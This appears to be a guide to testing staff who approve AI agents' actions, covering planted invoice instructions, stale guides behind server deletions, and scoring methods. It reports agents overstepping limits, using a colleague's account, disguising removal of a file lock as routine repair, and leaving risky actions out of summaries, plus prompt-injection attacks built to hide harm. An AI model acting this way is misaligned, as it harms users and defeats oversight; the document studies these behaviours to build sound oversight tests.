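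Stating the agent's limits in the written briefing can invalidate any of these scenarios. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether the request stated what the agent could touch. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of the tasks without that statement and in none of the tasks with it. The researchers concluded that a test that states the limits does not measure whether the agent can infer them. *SNARE* (2026) reports a similar rate of overstepping, about one in five, across several agents and models on harmless tasks designed to provoke it.

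A test of people would have the same problem if the briefing reminded the clerk not to change bank details without a form, because it would measure whether they can follow a reminder. The employer should teach the rule well before the test, keep it in the staff handbook where the clerk can look it up, and leave it out of the briefing.

A clerk who sees (a) in the morning will be suspicious of (b) in the afternoon. The employer can use different suppliers, put plenty of ordinary work between the two scenarios, and vary which one comes first. A clerk is less likely to connect them if they appear weeks apart, in separate sessions.

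### What should follow a refusal

A clerk who denies the bank change has prevented one bad action, but a complete response in (a) has six parts. An assessor should record each part separately because people can do some and miss others.

| Step | (a) Planted text | (c) Access error |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | See that nobody requested the new bank details | See that the role is much wider than the job needs |
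| Stop | Deny the change | Deny the role |
| Contain | End the session, set the invoice aside and have the agent's access revoked | Tell the agent not to seek other access; end the session if it tries; revoke the role if anyone has granted it |
| Check earlier changes | Review what the agent has changed since it opened the invoice | Review what the agent did after the error, including any other logins it used |
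| Undo | Restore the old values by hand | Reverse anything the agent did with access it shouldn't have had |
| Report | Tell the security team and warn the supplier | Tell IT about the missing access and the role the agent requested |

Noticing a problem is different from stopping it, because a clerk can deny the change for no good reason, or recognise the problem and fail to deal with it, as a few participants did in Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment. Assessors can't see what a clerk notices, but they can see whether the clerk opened the invoice, searched for a form or asked the agent where the number came from. They could also ask for a one-line reason after each refusal, as long as they ask after the harmless controls too. "I didn't request this" is a good enough answer, even if the clerk doesn't call it a prompt injection.

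A clerk who denies the change but continues the session earns only part credit in (a), because the agent has already followed the planted text once and the text is still in the invoice and in the agent's working memory. In the script, the agent accepts the refusal, carries on for ten minutes, and then enters the same account in the payment file as a one-off exception. The clerk has another chance to stop it, but could have avoided the risk by ending the session.

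Repeated attempts help attackers. When CAISI tried each of five planted tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, so one failed attempt is poor evidence that the next will fail. CAISI tested a model from 2024, and the best current models resist far more attacks. It also ran each attempt separately, so the results don't cover what an agent does after a refusal.

The planted text may also have caused changes before the approval prompt appeared. In the script for (a), the agent has already replaced the supplier's phone number, which it can do without approval. A clerk who denies the bank change and then phones the supplier on the number now in the record will reach the attacker, who will confirm the new account. The record's history should show the old number and the time of the change, so that the clerk has a fair way to discover the replacement.

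If the clerk tells nobody about the invoice, a colleague's agent may read the same invoice the next morning, and that colleague may approve the change. Setting the invoice aside and reporting it therefore deserve separate credit, even when the clerk has already protected the payment.

Clerks may have learned from the software to deny an action and let the agent carry on. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives an instruction to find a safer way and continues. Anthropic designed it this way because the classifier sometimes blocks harmless actions, and ending the session each time would make long tasks impractical. This makes sense when the agent has merely overstepped while trying to finish its task. It is less suitable when a planted instruction led to the action, although Anthropic also scans incoming material for injections and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

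In (c), carrying on can be the right response if the clerk also sets a limit. The agent may legitimately need the purchase orders, and the clerk can solve that by arranging read access. But a bare refusal may lead the agent to look for another route, as the locked-file experiment suggests. The clerk should tell the agent not to use any other login or role, and check what it does next. If the clerk has already approved the wider role, someone has to revoke it, because it may stay active after the session ends.

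Many clerks won't be able to revoke access themselves, so promptly calling the right person should count as containing the problem. Someone must be available to take that call during the test.

Asking the agent to repair its own damage is also risky. In one of Lim and Neo's runs, an agent used a colleague's account without permission to submit some code for review. The user objected and asked whether the agent could close the submission, and the agent used the colleague's account again to do so. In (a), a clerk who tells the same agent to "put everything back" is relying on a system that has just followed an attacker's instructions. Restoring the old values by hand is slower but safer, and the clerk should save the log first so that the security team can see what happened.

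Ending the session and having the agent's access revoked can be the wrong response. If a clerk does both in (b), every other payment that afternoon may be late. Assessors should therefore record these steps in the harmless controls too, or people who shut everything down at the first surprise will score well.

### When the summary looks clean but the log does not

Scenario (a) gives the clerk a permission prompt, but many harmful actions never produce one. In a variant of (a), an administrator has let the agent update supplier records without approval. The agent follows the planted text, changes the supplier's bank details and finishes normally. In its summary, it reports that it reconciled 38 invoices and that two need attention. It leaves out the change to the bank details, although the log records it.

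Attackers can bring this about deliberately. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a competition in which an attack usually counted only if the agent did the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. In one scenario, the agent marked an email about a critical deadline as read, then gave the user a normal-looking summary that left it out. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their attacks, which real attackers rarely can, so these rates are probably higher than real attackers would achieve against the same models at work.

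An agent's summary of its work can be incomplete even when there is no attacker. In Jha and colleagues' experiment, agents left out about half of the riskier actions from their final reports, including 41% of those that had succeeded. One agent, in a mode that pushed it to keep going until it reached its goal, got round a network block and saved instructions for doing so in its long-term memory. It told the user that it had got round the block but not that it had saved the instructions. A later session could have used them, which is another reason to check earlier changes as well as the final result.

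In the variant, the clerk's critical task is to find the new account and stop the payment to it before releasing the file. The cues are the log entry, the date on the supplier's record and an account number in the file preview that differs from last month's. A clerk can succeed by using any of them, for example by comparing the payment file with last month's without ever opening the log.

Dziemian and colleagues point out that logs are often too long and complicated for people to check effectively. A test that hides one line in a 2,000-line log would mainly measure patience. If the real tool can filter the log to show only changes, the test copy should too, and the clerk should have time to use the filter. If the real tool has no such filter, repeated failures may be a reason to change the tool.

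The wording of a log can also mislead. In one of Lim and Neo's runs, GPT-5.6 Terra recognised that a file was deliberately locked and removed the lock, but described each step as a routine repair to the file's permissions. A user reading those descriptions would have thought the agent was fixing a fault. The test writer can create an easier version of the scenario with the log entry "bank details changed" and a harder one with "supplier record synchronised". In both versions, the log must show the old and new account numbers so that the clerk has a fair way to discover what happened.

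This variant also needs a harmless control, because agents often leave trivial details out of their summaries and a gap between summary and log isn't always a fault. In the control, the summary again omits a change to the supplier's record, but the agent has only corrected a misspelt street name, which it is allowed to do. The clerk should check the entry, see that the bank account is unchanged, and release the file on time.

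## Test scenarios for stale sources

A stale source can cause harm without an attacker, planted text or any overreach by the agent.

Amazon says that one of several outages on its shopping site in early 2026 resulted from an engineer following inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company blames systems that let a user error spread too far, and says the cause was unrelated to AI. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. On either account, the engineer could have checked the advice before acting on it, and a test can measure whether staff do so.

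### How outdated material reaches an action

Many agents find documents by similarity search, which ranks stored text by how closely it matches a question, regardless of the text's age. If a company's files contain both "server 14 is a spare" and "server 14 runs payroll", both match a question about server 14 roughly equally well. Murshed (2026) tested this in *StaleBench* on 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for. For questions about the present, the search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time.

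Models answer more accurately when they can see dates. Murshed gave two models the top five search results and asked them the same questions. They answered 56% and 61% correctly without dates, and both reached 96% when the year was shown beside each statement. Models lose this benefit if a guide is undated or if software drops the date before passing the text on. Without visible dates, putting the newest result first cut one model's accuracy from 56% to 33%, while removing the superseded versions raised it to about 98%.

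Marking a document as superseded doesn't always keep it out of use. In Murshed's tests, Graphiti, a memory system for agents, correctly marked most replaced facts as invalid, but its default search didn't use the marks. The search returned the current fact first 35% of the time, compared with 83% when Murshed made it use them. Old policies cause particular trouble because organisations revise them and upload them again in different wording, so several versions accumulate, as Sediqin and Thoppanahalli (2026) note in *GVD*. Checking where a document came from doesn't help either, because, as *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) points out, a revoked policy is the organisation's own and passes every such check.

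An agent may also rely on a cached record, a copy or summary it saved earlier and hasn't refreshed. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave models six one-line notes, each linked to its source, and let them open two sources before making a business decision. One note ruled out an action that a newer record allowed. The models opened that note's source in about one run in five, and followed the outdated rule in about three-quarters of runs.

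The models' errors came almost entirely from choosing the wrong sources to look up. When Nakayashiki made sure that one of the two sources they opened was the relevant one, their decisions matched the current record in 145 of 150 runs, up from 34. They also chose the right source far more often when they could open four. A busy operator has a similar problem, because many statements look settled and there is time to check only a few.

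Sometimes the agent has access to both the outdated and the current version. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026) describes a case in which a revised memo corrected an interview count from 43 to 34 and added a new row with a count of 23, while the workspace record still showed 32. When asked for the figure in the new row, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the evaluation, answered 34 instead of 23.

### What models do with conflicting sources

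Having the current document is often not enough for a model to answer correctly. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models on facts that had changed on Wikipedia. Adding an outdated passage cut performance by at least 20%, even when the current passage was also there. An outdated passage alone was worse than no passage, because models gave confident wrong answers when they would otherwise have admitted they didn't know. These models could see when each document was last modified and were told to prefer the newest information. Murshed's models handled dates much better, but they read single sentences rather than passages.

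Agents may notice a conflict and still follow the outdated source. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small software projects in which a file of standing instructions contradicted the existing code. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in all but one of its 80 runs, yet followed the file in 86.2% of its choices in those runs. *STALE* (2026), a test of assistants' memory, similarly found that a model may recognise that a fact is outdated without applying the new one.

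Xu and Wu trace the behaviour to a defence against prompt injection. Developers train models to rank instructions above anything a tool returns, so that text hidden in a file they read can't redirect them. The model receives the standing file as an instruction and the code as tool output, so it follows the file over the code even when the file is wrong.

One added sentence told the agent to follow the code when the file disagreed with it. This raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. An operator could write a similar sentence about a guide and an inventory. But the file was the outdated source in all 40 projects, so the experiment didn't test the sentence's effect when the file was right and the code was wrong.

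Claude Code's warnings came in its final reply. That is useful for code that somebody will review, but too late for a deletion.

### How often people notice

The closest evidence on people comes from hospitals. *Participation in EHR based simulation improves recognition of patient safety issues* (Stephenson, Gorsuch and colleagues, 2014) tested 116 trainee doctors at Oregon Health and Science University using two simulated intensive-care cases. Each trainee had ten minutes to search an electronic record containing 14 safety problems, then presented the changes they would make to the patient's care. First-time participants found 39.5% of the problems in one case and 39.4% in the other.

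Scores varied widely. First-year trainees found 30% of the problems, more senior residents 42%, and fellows, who are training in a specialty, 49%. Among the first 38 people the university tested, individual scores ranged from 6% to 73%.

One of the planted problems closely resembled a stale source. A patient's antibiotic dose was suitable while the kidneys were failing but became too low once they recovered. Across the two cases, only 21% of first-time participants noticed that the dose was wrong. The order looked normal, and a doctor had to compare it with newer test results to see the problem.

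Twenty-five trainees took the other case at least a week later, after a debriefing that showed them what they had missed and where to find it. Their average rose from about 40% to 63%. No comparison group repeated the test without the debriefing, so some of the gain may have come from knowing that the record contained planted problems.

Consulting colleagues also helped people recognise problems in *Use of a novel, electronic health record-centered, interprofessional ICU rounding simulation* (Bordley, Sakata and colleagues, 2018). Working alone, first-year doctors recognised 30.4% of the problems, pharmacists 19.6% and nurses 15.6%. The 28 teams recognised 68.6% when they discussed the patient together. This is another reason to let operators consult someone during a test if they could do so at work.

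*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect of wrong advice from software, which the Oregon participants did not receive. In the study, 120 medical students in their last two years each worked through nine prescribing scenarios, each with one medicine that was unsafe for the patient. The software gave no alerts in a third of the scenarios, correctly flagged the unsafe medicine in another third, and missed it and flagged a safe one in the rest.

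| Software's advice | Unsafe medicine missed | Safe medicine wrongly withheld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The students could open a reliable drug reference from the same screen. The researchers had warned them that alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to always double-check. The students were inexperienced and no real patient was at risk, so the rates may not apply to practising doctors. But the experiment shows that a warning and a good reference, even together, don't ensure that people catch wrong advice.

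Experience gives staff some protection against wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

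### One scenario in full

In one proposed scenario, the operator is an IT administrator whose company wants to cut its hosting bill. It is November, and a colleague has asked the agent to "remove the old test servers we no longer need". The agent finds a maintenance guide from February of the previous year, which lists 12 servers as safe to delete, and starts working through the list. The seventh permission prompt reads: "Delete server 14 and its disks. Listed as unused in the maintenance guide."

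The guide was correct when it was written, but in June of this year the payroll team moved its software onto server 14. The company's inventory, its official record of servers, shows the server as live, lists payroll as its owner and gives the date of the change. Staff learned well before the test that they must check the inventory before approving any deletion.

The operator's critical task is to keep the agent from deleting server 14. They must do this before clicking "approve", because the deletion starts at once and includes the disks. The cue is the prompt, which names the server and the guide. The operator must look up server 14's current inventory entry and read its status and owner. Reopening the guide doesn't count, since it will only confirm the agent's proposal. Phoning the payroll team should count, because it would provide the same information as the inventory entry. After denying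 the deletion, the operator should report the outdated guide, or the agent may propose the same deletion next month.

Inventories go stale too, so the employer has to establish before the test which record is authoritative. The test writer then has to make the other evidence consistent with that record. If the inventory lists server 14 as live, the server's activity page should show traffic, and the person playing the payroll team should confirm that the team uses it.

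The request is deliberately vague. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), two models used an outdated folder in 20 and 19 of 20 runs when the bug report was vague, and in 4 and 12 when it named the faulty function. The word "old" may also matter, because *STALE* found that models are easily misled by questions that assume outdated information is still true.

Some operators will rewrite the request to tell the agent to follow the inventory wherever it disagrees with the guide. The scripted agent should then leave server 14 alone, and the assessor should credit the operator with preventing the fault. That operator still needs another scenario to test whether they check a deletion the agent proposes.

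### Why the test needs four versions

An operator could handle server 14 correctly just by noticing that the guide is old. To show whether the operator checked that the guide was correct, the test has to vary the guide's age and accuracy independently. Each version of the test uses a different server, with routine work in between.

| Version | What the operator can find | Right decision | Decision under "reject anything old" |
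|---|---|---|---|
| Old and wrong | Guide from last year; inventory shows the server is live | Deny | Deny |
| Old but still valid | Guide from last year; inventory shows the server is retired | Approve | Deny |
| New and right | Guide from last week; inventory shows the server is retired | Approve | Approve |
| New but wrong | Guide from last week, but its author copied last year's list; inventory shows the server is live | Deny | Approve |

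The test needs four guides: one old and wrong, one new and right, one old but valid, and one new but wrong. With only the first two, someone could get full marks by rejecting anything old, without opening the inventory. The old but valid guide exposes needless refusals, and the new but wrong guide exposes deletions that this shortcut would let through.

When all four versions appear equally often, half of the old guides and half of the new ones are wrong, so a guide's age doesn't help staff choose the right answer. Staff who reject anything old get two of the four decisions right, as do those who approve everything or deny everything. Staff who check the inventory get all four right. Someone guessing at random would also get all four right one time in 16, so one set is weak evidence about any individual.

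Old workplace guides are probably wrong more often than new ones, so an operator who sees an old date and decides to check the guide has used the date well. The test shouldn't discourage this, but an operator who judges the guide by its date instead of checking it has made a mistake.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared safeguards for 16 kinds of operation, including deletions, when a record changed after the agent read it but before the agent acted on it. One safeguard blocked the action if the record had a new version number. Another blocked it only if the conditions that made the action safe no longer held. Both stopped every unsafe action in the main scripted tests, but the version check also blocked 80% of the harmless cases, while the condition check blocked none.

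However, the condition check missed all five additional hazards that depended on facts outside its list of conditions. An employer's checking rule can fail in the same way. If a server's inventory entry lists its owner but not the other systems that depend on it, an operator can follow the rule and still approve a harmful deletion.

### Scoring a right decision reached without checking

The assessor should score the decision and the lookup separately. The simulator's log shows whether the operator opened the inventory entry before clicking, and a check made afterwards doesn't count. *The Impact of Electronic Health Record–Based Simulation During Intern Boot Camp* describes earlier studies that collected similar information by tracking trainees' eyes and screens to see which parts of the electronic health record they used.

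Suppose an operator approves the deletion without opening the inventory, in the version of the test where the guide is old but still valid. The decision is right, but the same click would have deleted the payroll server in the version where the guide is old and wrong. The assessor should record the decision as "right, unchecked", give no credit for the lookup, and not count it as evidence that the operator can catch a stale guide.

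Denying a deletion without checking is less serious than approving one without checking. In the old and wrong version, an operator who does this still completes the critical task, because the payroll server survives, but earns no credit for the lookup. An operator who always does this will leave the company paying for unused servers. The score sheet needs separate entries for unchecked approvals and unchecked denials, since an approval risks losing a live system while a denial mostly costs money.

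The log can miss legitimate checks, such as a phone call or a question to a colleague. Asking staff for a one-line reason for each decision, as in the invoice scenarios, can capture them. "Payroll told me they're using it" deserves credit as a check, provided the call took place, but "the guide looked old" doesn't because it doesn't describe a check.

An operator can open the right page without taking in what it says. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which people looked at all the information they needed and still followed wrong advice, and some participants in the programming experiment made a similar mistake with silent defects. An operator who opens server 14's entry and then approves the deletion should get credit for the lookup but fail the critical task. A reminder to check wouldn't help, because the operator already looked. They may need practice reading the inventory, or the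 inventory may need to show "live" more clearly.

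## Scoring a test and setting the pass mark

After a session, the assessor knows how many planted faults the operator stopped and how many legitimate actions they stopped by mistake. For example, two operators might each handle 50 proposed actions, ten of them faulty.

| | Faults stopped | Legitimate actions stopped | All decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 9 of 10 | 8 of 40 | 41 of 50 |
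| Operator B | 6 of 10 | 1 of 40 | 45 of 50 |

A looks much better on faults alone, while B looks better on total correct decisions. Neither count shows whether one of them is better at recognising a fault.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, has separate measures for sensitivity and response bias. Sensitivity (d') is how well people distinguish faults from legitimate actions, and response bias (c) is how readily they stop actions.

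d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(20%) is −0.84. Operator A therefore has a d' of 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 and a c of −0.22. For operator B, d' is 2.21 and c is 0.85.

A d' of zero means the operator is guessing. A negative c means they stop actions readily, and a positive c means they want strong evidence before stopping one. So A and B tell faulty actions from sound ones about equally well, but B lets more actions through. More training in spotting faults might not help B much. B may just need to be told that it is fine to stop a payment and ask.

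With only ten faults, each d' here is a rough estimate with a standard error of about 0.6, so the gap of 0.09 between the operators could easily be due to chance. The gap in bias is more than twice its standard error and is probably real.

The formulas break down when someone stops every fault or stops no legitimate action, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) recommend adding a half to the count and one to the total, which turns ten out of ten into 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. They are developing a commercial test of AI use, but the correction is standard. They also advise estimating d' across several exercises. Two people's d' values are comparable only if they had equally difficult material, since anyone will score well if the harmless controls look nothing like the faults.

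Which operator is the greater risk depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is faulty, a missed fault costs £4,180, and wrongly stopping a payment costs £5 in staff time. Over 1,000 payments, A's mistakes would cost about £1,420 on average and B's about £1,800. If a wrongful stop costs £10 instead, A's mistakes would cost about £2,420 and B's about £1,920.

Signal detection theory also gives the best threshold. An operator should stop an action when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty action as from a legitimate one. If correct decisions carry no extra benefit, then

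β = (legitimate actions ÷ faulty actions) × (cost of a wrongful stop ÷ cost of a miss)

If each stop costs £5, β is 999 × 5 ÷ 4,180, or about 1.2, so the operator should stop a payment once the evidence points even slightly towards a fault. But in the test, one action in five is faulty, and β falls to about 0.005. A candidate who senses that faults are common has good reason to stop almost anything odd. The assessor therefore can't assume that an operator will stop actions as readily at work as in the test.

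### What can shift a person's bias

An AI system's advice can change how much evidence people require without noticeably changing how well they do the task. In an online experiment reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. People who received its recommendations accepted a theme on weaker evidence than people working alone, with the criterion (c) lower by 0.19 to 0.34. Neither sensitivity (d') nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. The threshold barely changed when the system helped people explore the evidence without recommending an answer.

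People who knew more about the task had a higher d', but their knowledge had no detectable effect on the threshold. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices. That conclusion goes rather far, because the participants were members of the public doing word puzzles. Still, an assessor who looks only at accuracy could miss a change like this after a software update.

Instructions can shift bias too. Duolingo runs an online English exam and uses software to flag typing that looks copied from another source. Human proctors then watch the video and accept or reject each alert. For *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) attached fake alerts to 170 exam sessions that had already passed the security checks. Duolingo's proctors reviewed these alerts during their normal work, without knowing that any were fake, and rejected 50% of them.

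Duolingo then changed the guidelines. It removed irregular typing from the list of suspicious signs, added the presence of an outside resource, and told proctors to uphold an alert only if they saw suspicious behaviour on the video. In a second round, with 170 different sessions, proctors rejected 71% of the fake alerts, but they also rejected more of the genuine ones (13%, up from 9%).

If upholding a genuine alert counts as a hit and upholding a fake one as a false alarm, the proctors' response criterion (c) rose from −0.67 to −0.29, meaning they wanted more evidence than before to accuse anyone. Their sensitivity (d') rose from 1.34 to 1.68, which suggests that they also got better at telling genuine alerts from fake ones. Both calculations assume that every genuine alert was correct, which the researchers couldn't verify. The two rounds were also months apart, so something other than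 the guidelines may have changed.

Rejection rates differed widely between groups of test takers, which the averages don't show. In the first round, proctors rejected 68% of fake alerts about Western test takers, 40% of those about Indians and 18% of those about Chinese test takers. The second-round figures were 87%, 58% and 71%. Each group had only 15 to 30 people, so the exact size of the differences is uncertain. An accounts clerk could likewise be strict with some suppliers and lenient with others. A test writer can check for this by giving the same fault to suppliers with different kinds of names.

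### Grading what people did

Hits and false alarms measure only the decision to stop an action. The assessor must also grade what the clerk does next, using evidence the assessor can observe directly or find in the log.

The NRC grades a reactor operator's mistakes by their consequences.

| Grade | What qualifies | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Performance deficiency | An action, omission or statement that falls short of an established standard, such as a procedure | 1 |
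| Significant | A mistake that, for example, forces an avoidable reactor shutdown or changes power by more than 10% | 2 |
| Critical | A mistake on a critical task | 3 |

The points come off the applicant's rating for the skill involved, with smaller deductions for communication. An applicant with more than one critical deficiency fails the scenario test whatever their other marks. One critical deficiency isn't an automatic fail, but examiners can recommend failure for a single mistake with serious safety consequences if the NRC's licensing programme office agrees.

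Applicants are also accountable for mistakes that a crewmate corrects. Examiners grade what would have happened without the correction. By the same rule, a clerk who approves the wrong account would lose marks even if a manager noticed before the bank sent the money, because the clerk hasn't shown that they can protect the company.

Critical deficiencies are rare. NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Effectiveness Review* (2024) counted 11, along with 27 significant ones, in 75 operating tests over two years. At most five applicants could have had more than one, and 883 people took licensing exams in nearly the same period, so the "more than one" rule can have decided very few results. Critical deficiencies may be rare because plants send only well-prepared applicants or because the tests are too easy, but the counts don't show which.

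The review also found that, in 14 tests the NRC audited closely, two critical tasks were impossible to fail. For one of these tasks, the crew could not reach the procedure step that marked the deadline without having already completed it. A quick check for an office test is to have somebody run each scenario, approve everything, and confirm that they fail.

Nobody has tried the nuclear grades on AI tools, but they could apply roughly like this. Letting money go to an attacker's account would be critical. Giving the agent an administrator role but removing it before it was used might be significant, and forgetting to report a planted instruction would normally be an ordinary deficiency. A test with only one critical task can't use the "more than one" rule, so the employer would have to decide in advance whether failing that task is enough to fail the test.

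Adding up marks for everything would let a clerk who lost £4,180 make up for it with an excellent report. Peh and colleagues prevent this by capping the mark for the whole task after a serious failure. When they tried their rules on simulated candidates with one task per skill, a single careless slip failed the entire test. This no longer happened when each skill had two shorter tasks, but a leak of private information still failed the candidate on the relevant skill.

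They reserve the cap for mistakes that a competent person working without AI would almost never make. That condition is less suitable for payments, because competent clerks sometimes paid an out-of-date account before anyone had an AI agent, and the money is just as hard to recover. The NRC's emphasis on consequences seems a better basis for deciding which mistakes are critical.

After the candidate submits the work, Peh and colleagues also switch off the AI and ask the candidate what the work contains. An accurate description earns credit even if the work is wrong, because the marker has already penalised the mistake. An assessor could ask the clerk which account received the money and where the number came from. A clerk who paid the wrong account but answers correctly needs different help from one who cannot answer.

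Assessors should record the time taken but not give marks for speed, because the fastest candidate will be the one who approves everything without reading it. They also shouldn't give marks for the candidate's confidence, which didn't distinguish good work from bad in the programming experiment.

### Whether assessors agree

A simulator log is enough to score many items, such as whether the clerk opened the supplier's record before denying the payment. An assessor still has to judge whether a stated reason makes sense or whether a report gave the security team what it needed. Aviation researchers have measured how well assessors agree on such judgements.

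In *As Assessment of Instructor/Evaluator's Inter-rater Reliability*, Goldsmith, Johnson and colleagues showed 28 airline instructors the same 25-minute video of a simulated flight. The instructors marked each of 29 actions as observed or not observed, and on average they matched the correct answer 79.6% of the time. An instructor who marked every action as observed without watching would have scored almost the same, 79.3%, because the crew had performed 23 of the 29 actions.

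The instructors' marks correlated 0.38 with each other's on average and 0.47 with the correct answers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. They credited the crew with 32% of the actions it hadn't performed and missed 17% of those it had. Neither flying hours nor time as an instructor made a detectable difference.

The instructors were using the grade sheet for the first time, and some of them misread items on it. Without the three worst items, the instructors' accuracy on actions the crew had performed rose from 83% to 89%. Rewriting a few unclear items may therefore help as much as finding better assessors.

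General qualities are harder to grade than specific events. Brannick, Prince and Salas (2002), in *The Reliability of Instructor Evaluations of Crew Performance*, had two trained instructors rate 45 helicopter crews on a simulated mission. The instructors agreed well on specific behaviours, such as whether a crew kept out of icing conditions, and on how well it handled the icing problem overall. They agreed poorly on qualities such as decision making across the whole flight. An assessor should therefore grade how the clerk dealt with the changed bank details rather than give a general mark for "judgement".

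Some published figures are much higher than 0.38. George Mason University's *Scientific Evaluation of Aircrew Performance* reports agreement of 0.86 on teamwork and 0.85 on technical skill during rater training at a regional airline. These figures come from an index of how closely the grades cluster, so they are not comparable with correlations. If instructors gave every crew three out of four, they would agree perfectly on that index, even though nobody could tell from the grades which crews flew well.

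Assessors can also agree and all be wrong. Suppose three of them give full marks to a clerk who denied an injected payment but left the agent running. If the company's standard requires ending the session, their agreement makes the mistake harder to notice. Johnson and Goldsmith therefore recommend comparing assessors with a reference grade as well as with each other. Four to six senior instructors set that grade by applying the written standard to a video, replaying the relevant part when they disagree. If they can't settle on a grade, they remove the item from the grade sheet.

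An assessor's grades can correlate well with the reference grades even if the assessor is too strict or too lenient. For example, an assessor who marks everybody exactly one point too low has a perfect correlation. Johnson and Goldsmith therefore also calculate the average distance between an assessor's grades and the reference grades, which for this assessor would be one point.

In a calibration session, assessors grade a video independently, and an analyst works out these figures while they wait. The group then replays the moments they disagreed on most, and the assessors explain their grades. The discussion can show that an assessor has misunderstood the standard, or that the video or the grade sheet is unclear. For an office, the video could be a screen recording of a clerk's session.

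The best evidence that training helps comes from Xie's *Assessing and Improving Inter-Rater and Referent-Rater Agreement of Pilot Performance Evaluation*. In a controlled experiment with 29 flight instructors, a workshop significantly improved their agreement with each other and with the reference grades. The workshop covered how to observe behaviour, what each part of the grade means, and how to apply a common standard.

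Employers can also make marking fairer by using the same assessors for every candidate. NRC's *Operator Licensing Programs* (2026), guidance for new types of reactor, advises this. It prevents some candidates from getting a stricter assessor than others, but it doesn't correct a mistake that all the assessors share. If an AI model does some of the marking, Peh and colleagues suggest comparing its marks with those given by people, as with any other assessor. They also advise using a model from a different family than the AI that drafted the work, because language models tend to rate their own text more highly.

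### How little a short test proves

If a clerk stops all ten planted faults in a test, we can rule out only miss rates above 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. A clerk with a true miss rate of 26% would still have a 5% chance of stopping all ten.

If someone catches all n faults in a test, we can be 95% confident that their miss rate is no higher than 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Peh and colleagues use this formula to calculate an upper limit on how often an AI system could pass a test task by itself, and it also applies to missed faults.

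| To show that the miss rate is below | Faults needed, with none missed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

One miss makes the evidence considerably weaker. After nine catches in ten, the true miss rate could be as high as 39%.

Short tests also put people on the wrong side of the pass mark. If the mark is eight out of ten, somebody who catches only 70% of faults in the long run will pass 38% of the time, and somebody who catches 90% will fail 7% of the time. Raising the mark to nine makes the first error less likely but the second more likely, so reducing both requires a longer test.

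| Pass mark | Someone who catches 70% passes | Someone who catches 90% fails |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 38% | 7% |
| 9 of 10 | 15% | 26% |
| 32 of 40 | 11% | 2% |

These figures hold only if the faults are equally hard to catch and catching one doesn't affect the chance of catching the next. If a clerk becomes suspicious after the first fault, the second condition fails, and ten catches are even weaker evidence.

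Forty faults won't fit into one realistic session. An employer could combine a clerk's results from several sessions, as long as neither the tool nor the clerk's skill has changed much in between. Measuring a whole office is much easier. If ten clerks face six faults each and stop all 60, the employer can conclude that their average miss rate is below 5%, though one clerk's rate could be considerably higher.

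Guessing makes a short test even weaker. Peh and colleagues calculate how much information an item provides when people without the skill can sometimes pass it. If they can pass half the time, a test needs three times as many items as it would without guessing to be equally precise at the skill level where the item is most useful. If they can always pass, the item provides no information. This is true of a planted fault scored by itself, because denying everything always stops it. If credit also requires approving the matching harmless control, someone who denies everything gets no credit, and someone who tosses a coin for each decision gets it a quarter of the time.

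### Whether the score reflects the person or the test

A clerk's score depends partly on the scenario, the assessor and luck. Generalisability analysis estimates how much each of these contributes to the differences between scores. The employer needs results from several people on several scenarios, with more than one assessor for at least some of them. The analysis then produces a coefficient between 0 and 1 for how dependably the test ranks people:

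coefficient = P ÷ (P + (S + A + R ÷ r) ÷ n)

P is the variation between people. S is the variation from different people finding different scenarios hard, A is the variation from the AI behaving differently each time, and R is the variation from assessors. The test has n scenarios, and r assessors mark each one.

Suppose an employer finds that P is 1, S is 2, and A and R are 0.5 each. One scenario with one assessor gives a coefficient of 0.25. George Mason University puts the usual standard for research at about 0.70, which would take seven scenarios to reach. Adding a second assessor would not lower that number, but scripting the agent to behave identically for everyone would cut it to six.

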